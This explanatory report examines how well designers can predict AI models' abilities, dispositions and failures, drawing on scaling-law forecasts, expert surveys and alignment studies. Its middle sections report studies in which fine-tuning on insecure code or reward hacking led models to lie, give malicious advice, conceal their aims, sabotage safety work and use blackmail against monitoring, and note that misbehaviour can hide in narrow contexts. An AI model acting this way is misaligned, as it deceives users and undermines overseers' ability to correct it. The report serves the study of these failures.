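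*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one such technique, a neural network that learns from past training runs to predict scores on 66 tasks. Its mean absolute error was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of a standard scaling curve, which implies that the curve's error was only about 3.6%. This is compatible with the 39% result, because a task whose score hardly changes may follow no clear curve and still be easy to predict to within a few points. The network also uses data from the beginning of a training run to forecast the rest, which is easier than forecasting before training starts. In 76.6% of comparisons, it correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would end with the better score.

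Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts of 682 real training runs. The forecasters, which included 11 language models, saw the first 20% of each run, along with its settings and code, and had to predict the rest. A score of 0 meant doing no better than repeating the last value seen, and a score of 1 meant a perfect forecast. On the smooth loss curves of ordinary training, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and learns from the rewards it receives, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

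This difference matters for the prediction claim because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train reasoning models and agents. The original scaling laws describe the loss in the earlier, more predictable stage of training. However, Zhao and colleagues also found that showing a language model records of related runs reduced its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. A large laboratory has many such records, so it may forecast its own runs better than these results suggest.

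Designers can also learn from other people's finished models. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that models with the same perplexity have the same abilities, including ones nobody could have named in advance. If so, a developer catching up with a rival could study the rival's model to see what its own will do, but the developer in the lead has no such model. Lourie and colleagues, however, call the link between loss and abilities "far from absolute", since it varies with the training data and the task.

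*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses older models to estimate the best score a model can reach with a given amount of computation, after the later stages of training. Newer models mostly stayed within this limit, but they kept exceeding it in mathematics. A designer who treated the limit as fixed would have underestimated the mathematical ability of each new generation.

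### Predicting a jump before it happens

A jump is hardest to predict if every existing model is still at chance level, because a flat line of failures gives the forecaster no slope to extend. Snell and colleagues found a partial solution in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed earlier than an ordinary model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning examples bring the start forward further. The forecaster can therefore work backwards:

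1. Take a small model at several points in its training, when it still fails the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of it on different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which the copies begin to succeed.
4. Fit a curve to these results and extend it down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

The forecast assumes that the score on the task has a simple shape:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

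*L* is the model's loss and *B* is the score from guessing. The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, the threshold the forecaster wants to know, and then rises with slope *A* as the loss falls further.

Snell and colleagues predicted this threshold accurately on all four tests using only models with 3 billion parameters, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. They then removed the best of the small models to see how far in advance the method still worked. On MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), it predicted the threshold correctly from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for the jump. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, it needed models trained with about half that computation.

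OpenAI had reported successful predictions from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but for abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree. Snell and colleagues say their own results fall far short of this. Meta's Llama 2 models failed nearly every problem in a difficult programming test, and Snell and colleagues predicted that a version with about 325 billion parameters would begin to succeed, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

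The method needs a named task and examples, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

### Steady indexes and sudden benchmarks

Published models show the same contrast between averages and single abilities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the institute used data up to December 2025 to estimate that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise from the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025 to about 166 in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. With the newer data, Epoch AI estimates the rate at 14 points a year.

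This trend is only a few years old. Epoch AI found that progress after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending the earlier rate from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have given a forecast of about 153 for September 2026, which is 14 points too low, or a year's progress at the newer rate.

Forecasting the best score is also much easier than forecasting who will hold it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the typical leader kept it for about seven weeks.

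Scores on a single test can change far more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. An exact forecast would therefore have had to account for the software as well as the model.

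When scores rise this quickly, getting a release date slightly wrong makes a score forecast much less accurate. A forecaster who correctly predicted both models' standard scores, but expected GPT-6 Astra a few weeks after its actual release, would have been more than 30 points too low on 3 September.

### How expert forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier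 than the median expert had expected.

The set had only 15 hard problems, so a score of 33% means five solutions. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the previous best models had each solved one problem but had solved three between them. Compared with that combined total, the increase to five is much less dramatic.

The panel's forecasts in spring 2026 also look too low. One question was about the best 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

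Earlier forecasts missed in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament, and its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their answers with events up to mid-2025. Three questions were about AI performance on tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading. According to the report, experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. None of these probabilities is unreasonable alone, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. All three results were higher than forecast, but they are not independent, because faster progress in general would have raised them all.

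Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
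| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They did worse on consequences outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. One forecaster, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too high on the tests and much too low on revenue.

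Most of these people were early in AI careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They may have done well partly because progress was fast that year, which favors forecasters who expect fast progress. But their results also show how much the error depends on who is forecasting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that he was on the institute's panel and predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the other members. The real figure was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If unpredictability is the error of the best available forecaster, a panel's median forecast makes AI look less predictable than it is.

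Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

### What the designers themselves predict

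All these forecasters were outsiders. Designers know how much computation they plan to use, and they see results from unannounced models. OpenAI's staff had presumably seen GPT-5.2's test results some time before the model surprised the panel. An outsider's surprise is therefore weak evidence that the designers were surprised.

The laboratories publish far more measurements than forecasts, which makes it hard to check how well they predict their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives its agents' estimated success rates on the company's own research work. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. An average reveals little about a single job, since agents working alone succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those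 that involved launching one. OpenAI published these figures afterwards, and judging its forecasting would require knowing what it had expected in March.

The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its basic models over time and suggests using it to track progress and manage its pace. Perplexity suits this purpose because designers can forecast it well. But as in the addition example, a government that watched only perplexity could miss a dangerous new ability.

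Todd compared company leaders' public predictions from the past 18 months with events and found them slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months, but their predictions were still more accurate than most outsiders'. Their greater accuracy may come from private data, but it may also come from a habit of optimism, which happened to suit a period of rapid progress and also helps companies raise money.

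### Whether forecasts have become worse

Forecasts of particular abilities were already poor when models were much weaker. GPT-3's jump in addition came in 2020, and experts in 2022 underestimated progress on tests that are now easy. Nobody has asked the same forecasters comparable questions year after year, so there is no good measure of whether their errors have grown. The one-year forecasts for 2025 were more accurate than those from 2022, but different people made them and they covered a shorter period.

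Forecasting errors may grow because abilities now arrive faster, developers depend more on reinforcement learning, and people want forecasts for longer tasks, where small errors multiply. But forecasters also have better statistical methods and many more past training runs to learn from. There is little evidence that designers could once predict in detail abilities that did not exist yet, and lost that skill as their models improved.

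## Behaviour that training produces and designers did not specify

Designers may correctly forecast a new model's abilities and still be wrong about its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. Training rewards a model's outputs on a sample of tasks, and many dispositions can produce the same outputs on that sample. They lead to different behaviour only on other inputs.

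Suppose a furniture shop trains an assistant on thousands of conversations in which customers ask for refunds they are entitled to. The assistant earns a reward whenever it pays. Each of these dispositions would earn full marks:

| Disposition | Valid claim (in training) | Claim made three years late | "Is this sofa fireproof?" (it isn't) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shop's rules | Pays | Refuses | Says no |
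| Please the customer | Pays | Pays | Says yes |
| Check as little as possible | Pays | Pays | Guesses |

The designers can't tell from the rewards which assistant they have. Testing it with a late claim would expose an assistant that breaks the rules, but someone has to think of running that test. If training leaves out 20 situations with two possible responses each, 2²⁰ patterns of behaviour, or about a million, receive exactly the same reward. Some are more likely than others because the model's earlier training makes them easier to learn, and designers need to know which ones those are to predict how the model will tend to behave.

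### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied and gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a mid-2026 80,000 Hours interview, co-author Owain Evans describes the comparison conditions. The misbehaviour went away when the team removed the security holes from the training data. It also mostly went away when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misbehaviour depended on the model learning to harm an unsuspecting user, not just to write faulty code.

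How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study's rate was 20% on eight questions picked because their answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. For their replication, they wrote 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model rate the completions from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, completed the betrayal sentence with the speaker ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

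Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each one twice with different random settings. The table shows how many points worse each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
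| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.3 (may be chance) | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 1.0 (may be chance) | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.3 (may be chance) | 1.0 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

Only two of the 12 showed the effect both times. The models learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, designers could have stopped training early enough to avoid measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. To find that stopping point, they would have had to test saved copies of the model.

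Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no theory that predicted the result. His team also ran what he calls a "little survey", asking people to guess the result before revealing it, and the respondents did not expect it. He gave no figures, so the survey is weak evidence, though better than the researchers' own reports that they were surprised.

### Cheating on coding tasks

The insecure-code experiment was artificial, since few companies would train an assistant to sabotage its users. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried a more realistic version using reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score on a task without doing what the score was meant to measure. According to Evans, they put a Claude model through reinforcement learning much like Anthropic's usual training for coding, but included some tasks on which it could cheat. As the model learned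 to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. It concealed its aims from users, and when the researchers had it help code a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that honest solutions would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

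Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. One came from a scenario in which a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for a legal violation, and another from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to oppose a planned monitoring system. The five cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36, with higher scores meaning more misalignment. Misalignment rose as cheating began and did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. Models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed also ended up less misaligned than those that cheated. Jose and Stastny tested only one size of model, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows with capability.

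MacDiarmid and colleagues were following up the insecure-code result, so they had reason to suspect that cheating would spread to other behaviour. Their finding is therefore less surprising, although there is no sign that they predicted how strong the effect would be.

Anthropic trains "helpful-only" models, which answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so that staff can measure dangerous abilities. Evans says that some of these models had malicious tendencies of their own, which nobody had intended or noticed. This came to light in 2026, after the company's researchers had published on the subject, although the models may have been trained earlier.

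### Owls in the numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. Have it continue thousands of number sequences, and remove any output that contains anything but numbers.
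3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In the owl experiment, the student acquired the preference about 60% of the time. For comparison, a second student learned from numbers written by a model without the preference. Other versions of the experiment used computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and misalignment instead of a favourite animal.

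The mathematics of a single small training step helps to explain this. Let *δ* be the change to the original model's parameters that made the teacher love owls. If *J* describes how the outputs on number sequences respond to each parameter, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jδ*. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

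$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,|J\delta|^2 \ge 0$$

If a teacher model's preference for owls affects the numbers it generates at all, training a student model to imitate those numbers moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its preference. This result does not apply to a student whose original parameters differed from the teacher's, and Evans says that transmission between unrelated models is much weaker. The result also does not guarantee that the student's preference will grow enough to notice.

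van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples for each trait. They confirmed it for the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B, and extended it to politicians. Qwen named Donald Trump in 0.06% of answers after the comparison training and 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. But it named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. Ministral, a French model of about the same size, was almost unaffected.

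Transmission also depends on small details of the method. Most of the experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small addition to a model's parameters and leaving the parameters themselves unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transmission was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. The prompt mattered as well. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the opening instructions matched those in training, but in 12.9% when they were blank, not far above the original 8.9%. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same limits apply to OpenAI's models.

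The evidence that subliminal learning surprised researchers is that they said so. Even researchers who know about it find its details hard to predict. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected single-digit numbers to transmit the trait less well than three-digit numbers, because they leave less room for a hidden signal, but the single-digit numbers transmitted the trait better.

### Whether the effects grow with capability

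The best evidence that behaviour designers did not specify is stronger in larger and newer models comes from narrow fine-tuning. Across GPT-4o and the 12 open models, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the strength of emergent misalignment, and 0.90 when they trained the models on bad medical advice. Evans reported in his 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the older GPT-4o.

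He suggests that weaker models may be unable to identify why the insecure code is harmful. A stronger model may identify that the user has been deceived, so training meant to teach it about code may also teach it about deception. If so, capable models are harder to predict partly because they learn more from their training data than designers intended.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports a larger effect in larger models. In its experiments, models were repeatedly trained on answers they had written to harmful requests with the cue "Excellent" in the prompt. The change in their willingness to comply rose steadily with model size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The largest model's willingness rose by 64% on one test and 65% on another. But smaller models complied more readily before the training, so they had less room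 to get worse.

In other comparisons, such behaviour stayed level or declined as models became more capable. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were less misaligned, though the result may be due to chance. Ministral, though slightly larger than Qwen, was much less affected by subliminal learning, and Evans says the effect appears even in tiny networks that recognise handwriting. He also says older, weaker models were more likely to drift into another character mid-conversation. Companies have since worked hard to make their assistants consistent.

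A stronger effect may also be no harder to predict. In Schreiber and Goldstein's table, most of the smaller models showed no reliable effect on either run, while DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected model, showed one on both. The hardest models to predict would have been the three that became misaligned on one run but not clearly on the other, because an outcome is hardest to predict when the odds are even. Two runs per model are too few to establish this pattern, but it shows why a correlation between model size and the strength of the effect does not settle whether more capable models are harder to predict.

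### Explanations and their record of prediction

Several researchers argue that these results can now be explained. In Evans's account, a language model learns from the internet to imitate many kinds of people, and later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, its default. Insecure code fits a generally malicious assistant and an assistant that is malicious only about code equally well, so the model tends towards the one that was more probable beforehand. General malice was more probable because the internet contains many more examples of it.

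Researchers have found some support for this inside the models. A team at OpenAI found internal features associated with bad characters, and its models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they should adopt a "bad boy persona". Other researchers found that models trained on different harmful datasets had nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, a pattern of activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken.

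Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both the claim that emergent misalignment has a single direction and the claim that it is a change of character. They found similar directions in models trained on medical advice and models trained on financial advice, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

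Li and colleagues propose instead that misbehaviour spreads to whatever resembles the training data. Before any harmful training, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the data produced worse behaviour after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect ordering). The forecast is limited, however. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the layer of each model that worked best. They also used datasets already known to cause emergent misalignment, so they predicted which prompts would reveal it, not whether a new dataset would cause it.

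*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested predictors of subliminal learning, such as the strength of the teacher's preference. Several were strongly associated with how well the trait passed between copies of the same model, but they overlapped so much that it is hard to say which one matters.

The character account has had one success with a new kind of case. To test whether harmless data could also produce a bad character, Evans's team trained a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. The model then claimed to be Hitler and gave his political views, which the team had kept out of the data. However, Evans says they adjusted the set-up to get this result. They also discovered by accident that a model trained on obsolete names for birds may behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The character account explains that behaviour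 well, but nobody had used it to predict the behaviour, and it doesn't explain why only some models respond this way.

Jose and Stastny report a clearer failure to predict what training would do. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that cheating does not spread to other behaviour if the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny reproduced this result, so they had good reason to think that a model that already believed cheating was acceptable would also be safe. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. It defended this view under questioning and in debate, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The method did work when the documents linked cheating with particular ethical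 views that the model had not previously connected with it.

### Repairs that hide the problem

Inoculation prompting is less dependable than it first seemed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit from it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculation prompting and other common remedies can confine misbehaviour to certain contexts without eliminating it.

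In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they trained models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 25% with that mixture and 22.3% when only 20% was insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%.

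Dubiński and colleagues also retested the case in which a user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. The original study had found no emergent misalignment in that case, but GPT-4.1 showed it when the test questions resembled the training prompts. Designers can therefore miss a disposition even when they look for it, and it would be even harder to find in a model that recognises when it is being tested.

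### What automated repair shows about foresight

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways to fix ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents invented training methods, tried them on a small open model and kept improving whichever scored best.

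The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

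These results show that designers can reduce a failure quickly once they can measure it, though not always by much. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The study does not show that anyone can foresee a failure, because Chen and colleagues selected behaviours that the models already displayed and that had public tests. The agents found remedies by testing hundreds of methods, which they would not have needed to do if they could have predicted each method's effect on a model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents cannot work on a failure nobody has identified.

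Designers can forecast a model's dispositions from a training plan only where the plan resembles one that has already gone wrong. They know to worry about tasks that reward cheating, examples of harming an unsuspecting user, and data from a teacher model with unwanted traits, and they can make a fair guess at which prompts will bring out the resulting behaviour. For a new kind of training, they still have to train the model and test it, and they may not think of the question that would reveal the problem. These experiments suggest that a given mistake in the training data can change a larger model's behaviour more than a smaller one's. They do not show that designers have become worse at predicting dispositions, because nobody predicted those of weaker models reliably either.

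## Whether failures become more random as models improve

Designers can learn how a finished model fails by running it on the same task many times. If it makes the same mistake on every run, they can expect that mistake and either fix it or avoid giving the model such tasks. If it usually succeeds but occasionally fails for no visible reason, they can estimate how often it will fail but not when. A better model might therefore fail less often and still be harder to predict, if a larger share of its remaining failures were random.

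### Bias and variance

Suppose the designers of a coding agent ask it many times to write a program that adds up an invoice, and the correct total is $100. One version of the agent always writes a program that gives $103. Another version writes programs that give $97 half the time and $103 the other half. Both versions are wrong by $3 on every run, so each has an average squared error of 9.

Statisticians split this error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the average result and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. For squared errors,

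$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The version that always gives $103 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. The version that alternates averages $100, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9.

Hägele and colleagues use this split to describe how AI models fail. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors:

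$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}$$

A model that repeats the same mistakes on every run scores 0, and a model whose errors all come from variation between runs scores 1. Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed, so the variance they measure comes from randomly sampling words and, on some tests, from changing the worked examples in the prompt. In statistics textbooks, variance usually means the differences between models trained on different data.

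### The arithmetic of passing and failing

Many tests of software have only two results. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let *p* be the chance that the agent's code passes. The squared error is 1 whenever the code fails, so the average error is 1 − *p*. The average result is *p*, which makes the squared bias (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), the same amount of error that even a perfectly informed forecaster cannot avoid. Dividing the variance by the error gives

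$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

For a single test, error-incoherence is the success rate. For several tests, it is the average of the success rates, weighted by how often the agent fails each test. In other words, if someone picks one of the agent's failures at random, error-incoherence is the chance that the agent would pass the same test on a new run. The table applies the formula to three imaginary agents, each facing two tests.

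| Pass rates on the two tests | Total error | Total variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the highest error-incoherence fails only a fifth as often as the other two, and it is easier to predict than the agent that passes half the time because its total variance is smaller. Its high score can therefore reflect how rarely it fails. An agent that always misplaces a comma could score 0, and so could one that always deletes the backups. Error-incoherence alone doesn't show whether an agent is dangerous or safe, because that also depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does.

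A high score suggests that retrying will often work, but retrying only helps if someone notices the failure and the first attempt did no lasting damage.

### Longer work and more variable errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. Tasks included GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), MMLU, real software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being switched off. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests the code passed on each run, so the pass-or-fail arithmetic applies directly. For multiple-choice questions, they used a penalty based on the logarithm of the model's probabilities, and two other penalties gave similar results.

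They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, or by how many actions the agents took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task they measured. Some safety questions had no correct answer, so they measured how much the answers varied in meaning, which also rose with length. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about disconnection on nearly every run.

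Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the others but had clearly higher error-incoherence. Splitting agents' runs by number of actions gave the same result.

Yet instructing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chance to go back and correct its mistakes. So an unusually long run is a warning sign of error-incoherence, but the extra reasoning may not cause it.

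This work dates from the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. The same slopes may not hold for agents that now work for hours.

### Larger models and harder questions

The Qwen3 models share one design and come in several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, which makes them useful for studying scale. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent from run to run. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

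Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small language models of various sizes to copy a simple program that finds the bottom of a long, narrow bowl by taking downhill steps of a fixed size. Each model then took its own steps from new starting points. As model size increased, the models came closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The smallest models often got stuck on the way down, which reduced their variance because they stopped moving.

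*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar trend with another measure. Chakrabarti compared the probabilities each model gave to its possible next words with those a stronger model gave. The variable part made up 31% of the squared disagreement for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49% for the one with 14 billion. By his analysis, a model's uncertainty about its next word contains no information about this part, so that uncertainty cannot serve as a warning. But he measured variation between possible next words, not between the final results of whole runs, and the paper is a single-author preprint that others have yet to confirm.

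### Averaging several answers

Averaging repeated answers reduces variance but not bias. The sum of *E* independent answers, each with variance *V*, has variance *EV*. Dividing the sum by *E* divides its variance by *E*², so the average has variance *V*/*E*. If a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to about 0.23. The total error falls from 0.4 to 0.13, of which 0.1 is squared bias that further averaging would not reduce.

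Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of *E* answers, with *E* up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, as the theory predicts.

Averaging a model's outputs works better for questions than for actions. A hospital could ask a model for 32 readings of the same scan and average them, but a bank cannot average 32 versions of a payment. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, and an agent often cannot undo what it has done.

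### What critics said about the measure

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics objected that the experiments could not support such a broad conclusion.

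Some of the criticism concerned the ratio. One critic imagined a nearly perfect model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth. Almost all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, and the critic asked why that should reassure anyone that it would not act against people's interests. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, accepted the point about the broken program. But he thought the nearly perfect model would be reassuring, because any departures from its goal would differ between copies and from one day to the next. His reply is fair if the worry is a plan that needs many copies to cooperate for months, but a single erratic run could still take an irreversible action.

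Another critic questioned the comparison of long and short answers to the same question. Some questions may have only one answer that looks right at a glance but several that someone could defend at length. Long answers to such questions would vary more no matter who was reasoning, so the pattern might be due mostly to the questions rather than the models. This weakens the claim that longer reasoning makes models erratic, although the correlation between length and variation is still a useful warning.

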